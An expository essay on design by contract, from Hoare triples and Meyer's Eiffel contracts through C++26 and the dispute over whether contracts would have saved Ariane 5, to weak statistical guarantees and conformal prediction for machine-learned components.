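# Design by contract and its transfer to machine-learned components

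## What a software contract is and where the idea came from

Design by contract is a method of building software in which the programmer states what each component requires of its caller and what it guarantees in return. The component is usually a routine, a named piece of a program that other parts of the program can call. Its contract consists of a precondition, which the caller must satisfy, and a postcondition, which the routine must satisfy if the precondition held. The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer built the method into his programming language Eiffel in the 1980s, drawing on two decades of work by others on proving programs correct.

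A square-root routine is enough to show the parts. It takes a number x and returns a number r. Its precondition is x ≥ 0, since no real number squares to a negative one. Its postcondition is

r ≥ 0 and |r² − x| ≤ ε,

where ε is a tolerance that the contract states, say 0.001. The tolerance is there because a computer keeps only a limited number of digits and cannot hold √2 exactly. For x = 2 the answer 1.4142 passes, since its square misses 2 by about 0.00004. The answer 1.41 fails, with a miss of 0.0119, and −1.4142 fails because it is negative. For x = −4 the contract asks nothing of the routine, which may return zero, halt the program or run for ever. Nor does it prescribe a method: any way of finding r will do.

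Even this small contract has flaws. For x = 0.0001, the answer 0 passes, although the true root is 0.01. For numbers near 10²⁰, the usual 64-bit format spaces its values so widely that the square of the best available r can differ from x by thousands, and no programmer could meet the tolerance. The precondition therefore needs an upper limit on x as well. Such omissions are easy to make and sometimes serious. In 1996, an unwritten limit on one input value led to the loss of Europe's first Ariane 5 rocket.

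### Triples, and what they leave open

The usual notation for the claim that a program meets its contract is the Hoare triple, {P} S {Q}, where S is a piece of program and P and Q are statements about the values of its variables. It means that if P is true before S starts, Q is true when S completes. For the square root it reads

{x ≥ 0} r := sqrt(x) {r ≥ 0 and |r² − x| ≤ ε},

where the sign := stores the value on its right under the name on its left. C. A. R. Hoare, then at Queen's University Belfast, introduced the triple in 1969 (with the braces around the program instead of the conditions) together with a handful of rules for deriving triples from program text. The rule for assignment gives their flavour. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, observed that whatever is to be true of x after x := f must be true of f beforehand. If x ≥ 1 is to hold after x := x + 1, then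 x + 1 ≥ 1 must hold before it, which is to say x ≥ 0.

His worked example uses repeated subtraction to divide x by y, both non-negative whole numbers. The program sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0. Then, as long as y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. When 17 is divided by 5, r goes from 17 to 12, 7 and 2 as q goes from 0 to 1, 2 and 3. The proof rests on an invariant, a condition that holds throughout if it holds at the start, because every permitted step preserves it. Here the invariant is x = r + y·q. It holds at the start, when r = x and q = 0, and each pass preserves it by subtracting y from r and adding y to y·q. When the loop stops, r < y also holds, so q and r are the quotient and remainder.

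Hoare gave this program no precondition beyond the range of the numbers, but with y = 0 the loop subtracts zero for ever. The triple still holds, because it describes only what is true if the program finishes. Computer scientists call this partial correctness. Even a square-root routine that never returns is partially correct, whatever its postcondition. Total correctness also requires that the program finish, which in this case needs the precondition y > 0. Hoare himself pointed out that his method did not prove termination. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, had already done so by finding a quantity that decreases at every step and cannot decrease for ever. With y > 0, the remainder r is such a quantity.

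### From proofs to Eiffel

Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, a lecture at the Collège de France, traced the subject to a 1949 article by Alan Turing and one each by Floyd and Hoare. Floyd attached a proposition to each connection in a flowchart and required a proof for each box that if the proposition on the way in is true, so is the one on the way out. He claimed no originality and credited ideas of Perlis and Gorn. Hoare applied the scheme to program text. Forty years later Hoare (2009), in *Retrospective*, recalled wanting axioms strong enough for programmers to meet their responsibility to write correct programs, but weak enough to allow different implementations on different machines.

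Another line of work, from the 1970s, was the theory of abstract data types. It describes a data type by its operations and their properties, without specifying how the machine stores the data. For instance, a stack is anything that lets one push an item on and pop the latest one off. Popping requires a stack that isn't empty, so the description already contains a precondition.

Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, named program proving and abstract data types as his two main sources. His own aim was practical. He wanted guidelines for working programmers, who would write the conditions as ordinary true-or-false expressions inside the program, where a tool could extract them as documentation. He explained the idea with a courier service in Paris:

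| Party | Obligations | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Hand over a parcel of at most 5 kg, no side longer than 2 m; pay 100 francs | The parcel arrives within four hours |
| Supplier | Deliver the parcel within four hours | No need to handle parcels that are too big, too heavy or unpaid |

One party's obligation is the other's benefit. The client and the courier both know the minimum the courier must do.

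His programming example is a routine named `put_child`, which adds a node to a tree, a structure in which each node has one parent and any number of children. The caller passes a reference called `new`, and the precondition, `new /= Void`, requires that it point to an actual node. The postcondition requires that, after the call, the parent of `new` is the current node and `child_count = old child_count + 1`, where `old` marks the value on entry. Because of the precondition, `put_child` does not have to handle a reference that points to nothing, which corresponds to the bottom-right cell of the courier's table.

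A correct implementation satisfies both clauses, but so would a version that shuffled the existing children into a new order. Contracts in real programs are usually partial in this way.

A class invariant is a condition that applies to a whole class of objects rather than to a single routine. Meyer compared such conditions to the general laws that apply to every commercial contract. In a tree, for example, each child of a node must have that node as its parent. The invariant must hold once the program has created an object, and every routine open to outside callers must preserve it. It may fail temporarily while a routine is running, as it does when `put_child` is halfway through relinking the nodes.

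### Who answers for what

A precondition that fails during a run indicates a bug in the caller, while a postcondition that fails after a call that met the precondition indicates a bug in the supplier, the routine itself. Meyer insisted that a violation always means there is a bug, never just an unusual case. If callers may legitimately pass an empty reference, the programmer should drop the precondition that forbids it and handle the case in the routine's body.

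Assigning blame depends on what Meyer called the No Hidden Clauses rule. A caller that meets the stated conditions is entitled to the result, and the supplier may not add further conditions afterwards. Meyer noticed that the rule becomes less reliable when several processes run at once. Suppose a routine adds an item to a queue of limited length, with the precondition that the queue is not full. A caller tests for room, finds some, and makes the call. If another process takes the last place between the test and the call, the call fails even though the caller did everything the contract required.

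Textbooks of the time recommended the opposite approach, defensive programming, in which every routine checks everything, even what its caller has already checked. Meyer argued that this defeats its own purpose because each redundant check adds code that can itself go wrong and so require more checks. In his method, each condition belongs either in the precondition, which the caller must guarantee, or in an `if` inside the routine, but not both.

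Meyer argued that preconditions need not make every caller repeat the same test, because a caller can guarantee a condition without testing for it. A caller that computes sqrt(a² + b²), for example, needs no test, since a sum of squares cannot be negative. If many callers do need the test and all react to a failure in the same way, the precondition is too strong, and the supplier should handle that case. If they react differently, the tests belong in the callers. A general-purpose stack module, for instance, has no information about what an attempt to pop an empty stack means in a compiler.

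He also gave an example in which nobody took responsibility for an invalid argument. Ada was used for programs that computed missile trajectories, yet an Ada textbook contained a square-root routine that responded to a negative argument by printing a message and then returning normally to its caller.

The scheme assumes that a programmer wrote the calling code and can be at fault. A number that a user types or a reading from a sensor comes from outside the program, and no programmer has promised to keep it in range, so someone has to write a test for it where it enters the program.

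### Replacing a component

Meyer's theory also covers when one component may replace another. Object-oriented languages let a programmer define a new class as a variant of an old one and rewrite some of its routines. A caller written for the old class may then run a new routine without the caller's author knowing. Meyer treated the new routine as a subcontractor, which may require less than the original contract and deliver more, but may not require more or deliver less. For example, a courier that accepts parcels of up to 10 kg and delivers in two hours can take over the Paris contract, but a courier with a 3 kg limit cannot, however fast it is.

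In symbols, a routine S′ with precondition P′ and postcondition Q′ can replace one with P and Q if P implies P′ and Q′ implies Q. This follows from two of Hoare's rules. If {P′} S′ {Q′} holds, then any condition that implies P′ can also serve as the precondition, so {P} S′ {Q′} holds. Anything Q′ implies is also true when S′ finishes, so {P} S′ {Q} holds, which is the old contract. A square root routine with the tolerance tightened to 0.000001 passes this test. So does one that also accepts negative numbers down to −0.001 and returns 0 for them, since 0² differs from such an x by no more than the old tolerance of 0.001. A version that is ten times as accurate but requires x ≥ 1 fails, and would break callers that met the old precondition with a smaller x.

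Eiffel enforces the rule through its grammar. A programmer who redefines an inherited routine can change the old precondition only by adding an alternative with "or", which cannot make it stricter, and the old postcondition only by adding a clause with "and", which cannot make it weaker.

### Combining components

A proof about a whole program can use the contracts of its routines and ignore their bodies. Hoare's rule of composition covers steps in sequence. If {P} S₁ {R} and {R} S₂ {Q} hold, then so does {P} S₁; S₂ {Q}. For example, if S₁ computes s := a² + b² and S₂ takes the square root of s, then R is s ≥ 0, the postcondition of S₁ and the precondition of S₂.

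Many systems have no such order. In a car, for example, one component might estimate the speed while another controls the engine. The estimator's reading stays within 2 km/h of the true speed, assuming the car stays below 150 km/h. The controller keeps the car below 130 km/h, assuming the reading stays within 2 km/h of the true speed. Assume-guarantee reasoning proves such a system safe by showing that each component keeps its guarantee if the others keep theirs.

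Stated this simply, the argument is circular. Two people who each promise to pay once the other has paid may both keep their money forever without breaking a promise. Reasoning over time avoids the circularity. The proof shows that both guarantees hold at the start, and that each component meets its guarantee at the next moment if the other has met its own up to now. Neither can then be the first to fail, so neither fails. Loop invariants rely on the same reasoning, with passes through the loop instead of moments. The argument requires guarantees that hold without exception. If the estimator is accurate to within 2 km/h nearly always, rather than always, the conclusion about the car's speed no longer follows.

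### Proving a contract and checking it

A proof covers every permitted input before the program runs, but it takes a lot of work. Hoare conceded that proofs for nontrivial programs would not become common until far more powerful techniques existed. He also noted that a proof about program text applies to a running machine only if the compiler and hardware are correct. The usual alternative was testing, which he described as trying a reasonably wide variety of cases and then believing that the program would always work.

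Checking a contract at run time is easier than proving that the code always satisfies it. The program evaluates the precondition when a routine is called and the postcondition when it returns. Passing these checks doesn't guarantee that the routine will handle the next input correctly, but a failure exposes a bug close to its source. Meyer thought of such checks mainly as a debugging aid, and Eiffel let programmers choose how many to switch on. By default it checked only preconditions, on the reasoning that a released library is probably sound while the new program calling it probably is not.

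Detecting a violation also doesn't guarantee that the program can recover from it. In Eiffel, a failed check interrupts the routine, which can restore the invariant and then either try again or report failure to its caller. If the program has no alternative strategy, it produces a clear error message but still no answer.

Some conditions are impractical or impossible to check. Checking the postcondition of a square root takes only one multiplication and a few comparisons. Binary search, which finds an item by repeatedly halving a list, has the precondition that the list is sorted. Verifying that means reading the whole list, which takes longer than the search. Berne, Doumler and colleagues (2025) gave this example in *Contracts for C++*. They also gave a precondition that no check can verify, which is that a function supplied by the caller will eventually return. They concluded that checks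 written in code generally cover only part of the contract that the documentation states in words.

### Contracts in C++26

Their paper sets out the design for contracts in C++, one of the most widely used programming languages. The C++ standards committee had added an earlier design to the draft of its 2020 standard but removed it in 2019. In the new design, a programmer writes conditions after `pre` or `post` in a routine's declaration, or after `contract_assert` in its body. Whoever builds the program then chooses one of four ways to handle the conditions: "ignore" skips the check, "observe" reports a violation and continues, "enforce" reports it and stops the program, and "quick-enforce" stops the program immediately without a report.

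The design leaves out class invariants and any way to refer to old values, so a C++ programmer cannot directly write the `put_child` clause about the number of children. It also excludes conditions on virtual functions, the routines that a variant class may rewrite and to which Meyer's rule for subcontractors would apply. Berne and colleagues expect later extensions to add these features. They also warn against using the new conditions to validate input, because a build may ignore them.

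The heaviest objections to C++26 contract assertions were about the possibility of switching checks off. Nothing in the source code can guarantee that a given check will run. If several separately compiled files contain the same function under different settings, a simple implementation picks one version arbitrarily. In *C++26 Contract Assertions, Reasserted*, Doumler, Berne and colleagues (2025) answered that an ignored check does no more harm than a missing one, that programmers can still use an ordinary `if` for checks that must always run, and that developers of fast libraries would leave checks out if nobody could switch them off. This is convincing as long as everyone treats the conditions as backups to ordinary checks, but less so if a programmer reads `pre (x >= 0)` in a declaration and deletes her own test.

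The C++ committee voted in February 2025 to add contracts to the draft of C++26, by 100 to 14 with 12 abstentions. Neațu (2026), in *Are C++ Contracts Ready to Ship in C++26?*, counted more than 20 comments on contracts from national standards bodies and suggested considering a delay, perhaps to the 2029 standard. Sutter (2026), in *C++26 is done!*, reported that the committee still approved the finished text in March 2026, by 114 votes to 12 with 3 abstentions, and that the opposition came mainly from critics of contracts. The standard then still needed to pass an international approval ballot and be published.

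### What programmers write

In *Contracts in Practice* (2012), Estler, Furia and colleagues examined 21 open-source projects in Eiffel, C# and Java through more than 7,700 revisions. In two thirds of the projects, on average at least a third of the routines had a precondition or postcondition, and in seven projects at least half did. Preconditions and postconditions were about equally common. Programmers changed the bodies of routines much more often than their contracts, which is desirable if contracts are to serve as a stable interface.

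Most of the conditions were simple. Checks that a reference points to something, like the one in `put_child`, appeared in 36 to 93 per cent of preconditions in the Eiffel projects and in 80 to 96 per cent in the C# ones. Conditions about every element of a collection, such as "each item in the list is positive", hardly ever appeared in preconditions or postconditions. The square root's postcondition is unusually demanding by comparison, because it specifies what the routine computes.

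These figures describe programmers who were already enthusiastic about contracts. Estler and colleagues included only projects in which at least 5 per cent of the elements carried contracts, and just six of the 44 Java projects that officially used a contract notation met their criteria. Meyer was one of the researchers, and his group had developed one of the projects. *Fourteen Years of Software Engineering at ETH Zurich* (2017), a retrospective from the same university, rejects the saying that real programmers don't write contracts. The Estler study supports that rejection for programmers who have chosen a language or library with contracts, but it didn't measure how many others would write them.

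### Components that nobody wrote as rules

Developers cannot write down the conditions for some tasks. No formula specifies which images show a pedestrian, for example. For such tasks they use machine learning to build a learned component, a piece of software whose behaviour comes from fitting to examples instead of from written rules. The fitted program is called a model, and its adjustable numbers, often millions of them, are called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step to bring the model's answers on a collection of examples, the training set, closer to the right answers, which people have often supplied by hand as labels. Developers then measure how often the finished model is right on a test set, which is a collection of examples kept out of training. The score is an average over that one collection. Léon Bottou, a machine-learning researcher, calls the guarantee it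 supports a weak contract because it holds only for data resembling the test set.

Many of these models do perception, which means they turn sensor data, such as a camera image, into an estimate of some fact about the world, such as the distance to the car ahead. A natural postcondition would be that the estimate is within a metre of the actual distance, called the ground truth. This looks similar to the square root's tolerance, but a program that calls the square root can check the answer because it has both x and r, while a program that receives an estimate of 20 metres has only the image and the estimate. The ground truth is available for recorded examples that somebody has measured or labelled, but not on the road, where the program needs an estimate because it doesn't know the actual distance.

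## Ariane 5 and the precondition missing from reused code

The first Ariane 5 rocket, which had no learned components, broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its launch sequence, because a number in its code was too large for the format in which the computer had to store it. Press reports put the loss at half a billion dollars. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency CNES appointed an inquiry board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) presents the board's reconstruction of the failure from telemetry, the program code and the memory of two guidance units recovered near the launch pad.

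### The failure of 4 June 1996

Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference systems, which used gyroscopes and accelerometers to measure which way the rocket was pointing and how it was moving. The two units had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran in parallel as a backup. The main computer used the active unit's data to swivel the engine nozzles, and would switch to the backup if the active unit failed.

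The units' software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One part of it aligned the unit before launch by using gravity to work out which way was down and the Earth's rotation to work out which way was north. This calculation assumes that the rocket is standing still, so its results are meaningless after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier Ariane rockets, this meant that if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, launch staff could restart it without a fresh alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more, and still use a short launch window. They did so once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the developers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

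The alignment produces a value called the horizontal bias, which indicates how precise the alignment is and depends on the horizontal velocity that the unit senses. The program converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after engine ignition, or 30 seconds after lift-off, the bias in the backup unit became too large to convert. The processor raised an exception, a signal that it cannot complete an operation. The program had no specific instructions for handling an exception at that point, so the unit followed its general rule and shut down. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later.

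The active unit then sent a diagnostic bit pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned until it met the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees, the boosters tore away from the main stage, and the self-destruct system went off as designed. The alignment program would have stopped by itself about ten seconds after the units failed.

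The unit shut down because its specification required the processor to stop after any exception. The designers had been thinking of random hardware faults, where it makes sense to turn off the broken unit and use the other. But a design error is present in both units, so the rule switched off two units whose hardware was healthy. Lions and his colleagues thought the units could instead have kept sending their best estimates.

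### Why the programmers protected only four of seven variables

The developers had foreseen this kind of error. They checked every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables that might be too large to convert. Protecting a variable takes processor time, and they had set a target of using at most 80 per cent of the computer's capacity. They protected four of the variables and left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they judged that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

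The board confirmed that the bias cannot reach the limit during the first 40 seconds of an Ariane 4 flight. In terms of contracts, the conversion had a precondition that Ariane 4's trajectory guaranteed, so the programmers could leave out the test. But the guarantee depended on the rocket, and nobody had recorded it where someone moving the software to another rocket would see it. The board found no justification in the program text for leaving out the test. The partners had agreed on the assumption, but it was buried in a large amount of documentation.

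It is less clear how good the analysis was. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, a two-page column in the magazine *Computer*, treated it as a proof and argued that a programmer who has proved that something cannot happen may omit the check for it. The board, however, found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, and it concluded that the developers had not fully understood which values the bias might take after lift-off. The developers were right about Ariane 4 but may not have proved it. For Ariane 5, the partners agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the unit's requirements.

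### The case for a written precondition

Meyer and Jean-Marc Jézéquel, a computer scientist in Rennes, blamed the way the project had reused its software. According to them, an obscure part of a mission document did state that the bias had to fit into 16 bits, but the code did not. In Eiffel, they wrote, the conversion would have begun like this, where `require` introduces the precondition and `DOUBLE` is the type for 64-bit floating-point numbers:

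```
convert (horizontal_bias: DOUBLE): INTEGER is
    require
        horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias
```

Jézéquel and Meyer concluded that contracts would probably have prevented the crash, and they described three ways this might have happened. The programmers could have switched the checks on during testing and perhaps caught the error. A check could also have raised an exception during the flight, although Jézéquel and Meyer thought the project would have switched the checks off because processor time was short. They considered documentation the most important of the three. In their account, tools would have extracted the preconditions from the code, and any competent quality team would have checked every call against them and found that Ariane 5 violated the preconditions of the Ariane 4 routines.

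### What was wrong with the proposed contract

Ken Garlington, a Lockheed Martin engineer who had worked on flight-control software for the F-16 and F-22 fighters, replied at length in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997). He first objected that the precondition itself was neither correct nor complete. In the version he had read, on the Eiffel website, Jézéquel and Meyer declared the input as an integer. But the failure on flight 501 occurred while the program was converting a floating-point number to an integer. A routine that accepts only integers could not have run until that conversion was finished, so its precondition would have been checked too late. The printed article has the right type, so this objection concerns an error in the website version.

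His other objections apply to both. The condition has an upper limit but no lower one. A bias of −40,000 satisfies it and still does not fit into 16 bits. Without any rescaling, the condition should have been

−32,768 ≤ horizontal_bias ≤ 32,767.

Even this precondition may accept invalid values. Garlington took the bias to be a measure of error that should never be negative. On that reading, a value of −5 would convert successfully but still be wrong. The conversion routine should reject it only if its contract covers what the number means as well as whether it fits into 16 bits.

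Programs of this kind also often rescale a value before storing it, to make full use of the 16 bits. Garlington illustrated this with invented figures, in which biases from −25 to 25 are stretched to the range −32,768 to 32,767. A bias of 20 then becomes 26,214, but a bias of 30 would become about 39,320, which is too large to store. A programmer who set `Maximum_bias` to 32,767, the largest number the integer can hold, would let the 30 through, because the limit applies before rescaling and should be 25.

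Jézéquel and Meyer wrote their precondition after the accident, with the inquiry report in front of them and knowing which number had failed, yet they left out the lower bound. The omission would not have mattered on the day if the upper limit had been right, because the bias was too high rather than too low. But the original developers would have had to write conditions for all their variables without knowing which one would fail.

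### Would anyone have noticed?

A correct precondition also has to reach someone who can tell that the rocket will violate it. Garlington's *LONG* DRAFT (1997), an earlier version of the critique that he posted to Usenet, listed what a review would have needed. The condition had to be in the code, and the reviewers had to read the code instead of other documents. They also had to know enough about the whole rocket, pick this condition out from all the others, and have the right information about Ariane 5.

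Garlington doubted that the developers would have written the condition, given that they thought an overflow so unlikely. This is his weakest point, because the developers had already identified the horizontal bias as one of seven variables at risk. They had considered the condition and decided not to protect the variable, in order to save processor time. A precondition that the compiler leaves out of the finished program uses no processor time. A rule that programmers must write down even the conditions they decide not to check would have put this one on record.

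His point about information is much stronger. The bias is a calculated value, and no document was required to give its range on Ariane 5. A reviewer would have had to trace it back through the program to the velocities it depends on, then compare those with the planned flight. The partners had agreed to leave the planned flight out of the specification for the unit's supplier. A reviewer from the prime contractor could have looked it up, but that company had taken part in the agreement and had little reason to question it.

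The lack of a flight profile also undermines the argument from testing. Tests with Ariane 4's trajectory would have satisfied the precondition every time. The project simulated many complete Ariane 5 flights, but with software models in place of the two guidance units. It had planned to include the real units but decided against this in 1992, partly because they were considered already qualified and partly because the simulator could not produce precise enough signals for them. The board accepted these reasons as technically valid but thought the decision carried a definite risk. After the accident, investigators ran the units' software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

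Garlington concluded that an integrated test would have been enough to reveal the problem, without contracts or any other change to the code. The failure happened in normal operation on a normal flight path, with nothing else going wrong beforehand, so a test would very probably have covered it, and nobody could have overlooked a complete shutdown. In such a test, a precondition would only have made the cause easier to find. He also warned against testing with checks and flying without them. Removing them changes the program's timing, and he had documented Ada compilers that generated correct code with the checks on and incorrect code with them off.

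Leaving the checks on during the flight would have achieved even less. On flight 501, the processor detected the overflow and stopped, as the specification required. An Eiffel check would have detected the overflow a moment earlier, but the unit would still have shut down unless somebody had also changed the rule for handling exceptions.

### What remains of the claim

Jézéquel replied on a web page in August 1997 that contracts by themselves were neither sufficient nor necessary to save the rocket. He wrote that it was necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new setting, and that the article had only meant to make readers aware of this. In a newsgroup exchange titled *Rebuttal to Ariane paper* (1997), he added that reviewers would not have had to read the code, since any Eiffel compiler can extract the contracts from it. This addresses one of Garlington's doubts,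 but the extracted contract would still not have contained the trajectory of Ariane 5.

Meyer did not retreat as far. On Jézéquel's page he repeated that systematic use of design by contract would probably have avoided the crash. Three years later, in *Interresting thread in comp.lang.eiffel*, Meyer (2000) denied only that the article had claimed the Eiffel language by itself would have prevented the bug. Robert Dewar, an advocate of the rival language Ada, had objected to the reasoning, pointing out that a disaster like this is a chain of events and that almost any additional care at any link would have broken it. His objection is a good reason to say that design by contract "might have" avoided the crash, rather than "probably would have".

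A year later, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin (1998) reviewed the dispute and classified the failure as a requirements error, because the program did what Ariane 4 needed and nobody had carried its limits over to the requirements for Ariane 5. He therefore found Garlington's critique broadly correct and the argument of Jézéquel and Meyer fundamentally mistaken. But he agreed with their advice that programmers should state their assumptions about ranges. He argued that a language that forced programmers to write "no handler" beside an unprotected conversion would have drawn the safety examiners' attention to it, though he admitted that the examiners might still skim over it.

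The inquiry board had already recommended something very close to a precondition, though for the whole unit rather than one routine. It noted that the unit's specification mentioned none of the restrictions imposed by its implementation. It wrote that declaring such restrictions should be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and would have exposed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. This supports Jézéquel and Meyer more than Garlington allowed. To be useful to flight planners, however, the declaration would have had to give the limit as a horizontal velocity during the first 40 seconds, since they had no reason to know about a variable inside the alignment program. The board separately recommended including trajectory data in specifications and tests. Without that data, nobody could have compared the trajectory with the limit.

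Even for one number with a known limit, a precondition depends on people who think of it, write it correctly and have the data to check it. On Ariane 5, the limit was in the supplier's software, while another company was responsible for the design of the whole rocket, including its trajectory. In *Ariane 501* (1996), a press release on the inquiry, ESA promised to switch off the alignment after lift-off, stop the processor from shutting down after a fault, and run real trajectories on the unit's electronics. It also promised that equipment makers and the rocket's designers would systematically share information about how the units behave and how those units would be used in flight.

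## An object recogniser compared with a sorting routine

The condition missing from Ariane 5's software would have fitted on one line, but nobody can write such a line for a program that recognises objects in photographs. In a keynote in Lille, *Two big challenges in machine learning*, Léon Bottou (2015), then at Facebook AI Research, expected this to disrupt software engineering. He began with why engineers want specifications. The designer of a car with 30,000 parts does not work out the alloy and thread of every screw, because standard screws come with a known size and strength. Programmers can rely on specifications even more, because programs resemble mathematical proofs, and people can use a theorem without rereading its proof. Bottou linked this to how large software can grow, citing Debian, a free operating system that had about 400 million lines of code.

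### Connectedness and "mousiness"

Bottou compared two questions about a shape on a page, whether it is connected and whether it represents a mouse. A shape is connected if it is a single piece, meaning that a path over dark points joins any two of its dark points. An algorithm follows almost directly from this definition. The program marks one dark point, then keeps marking the dark neighbours of marked points until there are none left to mark. The shape is connected if every dark point is now marked. A programmer can prove that this gives the right answer for every drawing.

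People recognise a mouse at a glance, but nobody has a mathematical definition of "mousiness", so nobody can prove that a program recognises mice correctly. Developers can instead write rules of thumb or train a model on examples. Bottou observed that as the volume of data increases, rules become harder to define and training becomes more effective, which is why learning was becoming more common.

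He then imagined a clever programmer who puts an existing component to a new use. Suppose she finds anagrams by sorting the letters of each word, so that "listen" and "silent" both become "eilnst". This works even if the author of the sorting routine never thought of anagrams, because the contract guarantees that the output contains the same items as the input, in sorted order. If she instead uses a recogniser trained on photographs to identify objects in children's drawings, it may return nonsense, causing her program to fail. Bottou added that collecting new data and retraining may or may not help.

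In Meyer's scheme, a failure like this would be the fault of either the caller or the supplier, but here it is hard to blame either. The caller violated no stated precondition, and the supplier never claimed that the recogniser would work on drawings. The supplier could add the precondition "images that resemble the test set", but callers have no agreed way to decide whether an image meets it.

### What "less than 1% errors" covers

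Bottou called such guarantees weak contracts and illustrated them with a mock advertisement for DeepVisotron, a product that detects 1,000 categories of object "with less than 1% errors". The figure is the percentage of mistakes on one particular test set, and does not mean that the program errs at random on each picture.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recogniser gets 0.6 per cent of daytime images wrong and 12 per cent of night images. A test set of 10,000 images, 2 per cent of them taken at night, would then produce about 59 errors by day and 24 by night. That is 83 in all, or 0.83 per cent. A customer whose images are 40 per cent night scenes would see an error rate of

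0.6 × 0.6% + 0.4 × 12% ≈ 5.2%,

more than six times as high, although the model is the same and no worse at either kind of image. The advertised 1 per cent fails as soon as night images exceed 3.5 per cent of the mix.

Statisticians can allow for luck in the choice of test images. If the images are independent draws from one source, 83 errors in 10,000 give a one-sided 95 per cent upper bound of about 1.0 per cent on the error rate for that source. If the rate were any higher, fewer than one test set in twenty would contain 83 errors or fewer. But the bound applies only to a source with 2 per cent night images. A test set ten times as large, with the same mix, would bring the bound closer to 0.83 per cent, but the customer would learn nothing from it about the 5.2 per cent.

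An advertisement of this kind mixes up three promises. A sorting routine's contract covers every input. A bound of 1.0 per cent on the error rate covers only the average over a distribution, meaning the possible inputs and how often each occurs, so the recogniser may still fail on every image of some rare kind. The count of 83 errors is certain but covers only the test images. Inferring the average from the count requires assuming that later images come from the same distribution as the test images, and researchers call a violation of this assumption distribution shift. Extending the promise from the average to every input would require a specification.

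### Conformal prediction

The most exact form of a statistical postcondition comes from conformal prediction, a method that replaces a model's single answer with a set of possible answers. Its guarantee, called coverage, is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where X is a new input, Y the true answer, C(X) the set that the program returns and α an error rate that the user chooses. With α = 0.1, the set contains the truth at least 90 per cent of the time.

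The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) introduces the method through a version for numerical estimates. Suppose a model estimates the distance to the car ahead from a camera image. The developers measure the true distance in each of 99 images that they did not use in training, called the calibration set. They compute how far each estimate is from the truth and sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest. For 90 per cent coverage, they pick the error at position (1 − α)(n + 1) = 0.9 × 100 = 90. If that error is 1.4 metres and the model's next estimate is 20 metres, the program returns the interval from 18.6 to 21.4 metres.

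The proof starts by adding the unknown error on the new image to the 99 known ones. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. There is therefore a 90 per cent chance that it is among the 90 smallest, in which case the interval contains the true distance. This holds however good or bad the model is, but a poor model has large errors and so gets wide intervals. For object recognition, the same procedure uses a score for how badly a label fits an image and produces a set of labels, such as "pedestrian or cyclist".

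This is a real postcondition, and a caller can use the interval without knowing the ground truth. The precondition, which is more unusual, is that the 99 calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. A caller of a square-root routine can test whether x ≥ 0 by looking at x alone, but exchangeability is a relation between the new image and the calibration set, so no single image can prove that it has failed. A runtime monitor can at best compare a batch of incoming images with the calibration images.

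The 90 per cent coverage is also an average over the calibration sets the developers might have collected. About 6 per cent of sets with 99 examples would produce intervals whose long-run coverage is below 85 per cent. A larger calibration set makes such low coverage less likely.

### Why the guarantee is an average

If 2 per cent of images are taken at night, intervals that contain the true distance in 92 per cent of day images and no night images still contain it in 90 per cent of images overall. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a model that has memorised the examples making up 90 per cent of a population and fails on the rest can meet a 90 per cent guarantee without having learned anything general.

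A driver would prefer 90 per cent coverage for the image in front of the car. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, studied how closely a method can approach such a guarantee without assumptions about the distribution. Angelopoulos and his co-authors prove that no method can fully provide it unless its answers are useless. Suppose a method did guarantee 90 per cent coverage for each image under every possible distribution. For any image and any distance, say 500 metres, there is a distribution that matches the actual one except that this exact image turns up once in a billion draws, always with a true distance of 500 metres. To keep its guarantee there, the method must include 500 metres in its answer for this image at least 90 per cent of the time. But a calibration set of ordinary size would almost never contain the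 image, so the data would look the same as under the actual distribution. The method must therefore include 500 metres under the actual distribution too. The same holds for every other distance, so the interval is infinitely long at least 90 per cent of the time. The proof assumes only that no exact image has a positive probability of recurring, which is a fair description of camera images.

Developers can get coverage within groups if they choose the groups in advance. They can calibrate separately on day and night images and get 90 per cent coverage for each, but every group then needs its own calibration data. With eight night images, the formula requires the ninth-smallest of eight errors, which does not exist, so the interval for night images has to be unlimited. The list of groups is a partial specification that people have to write, and if they include night, rain and low sun but omit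 snow, the only guarantee that includes snow is the overall average.

### Coverage when the mix changes

The coverage guarantee no longer holds when distribution shift breaks exchangeability. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that this can happen even when the images themselves do not change. The study resampled a test set to alter only how common each diagnosis was, and coverage fell below the promised level.

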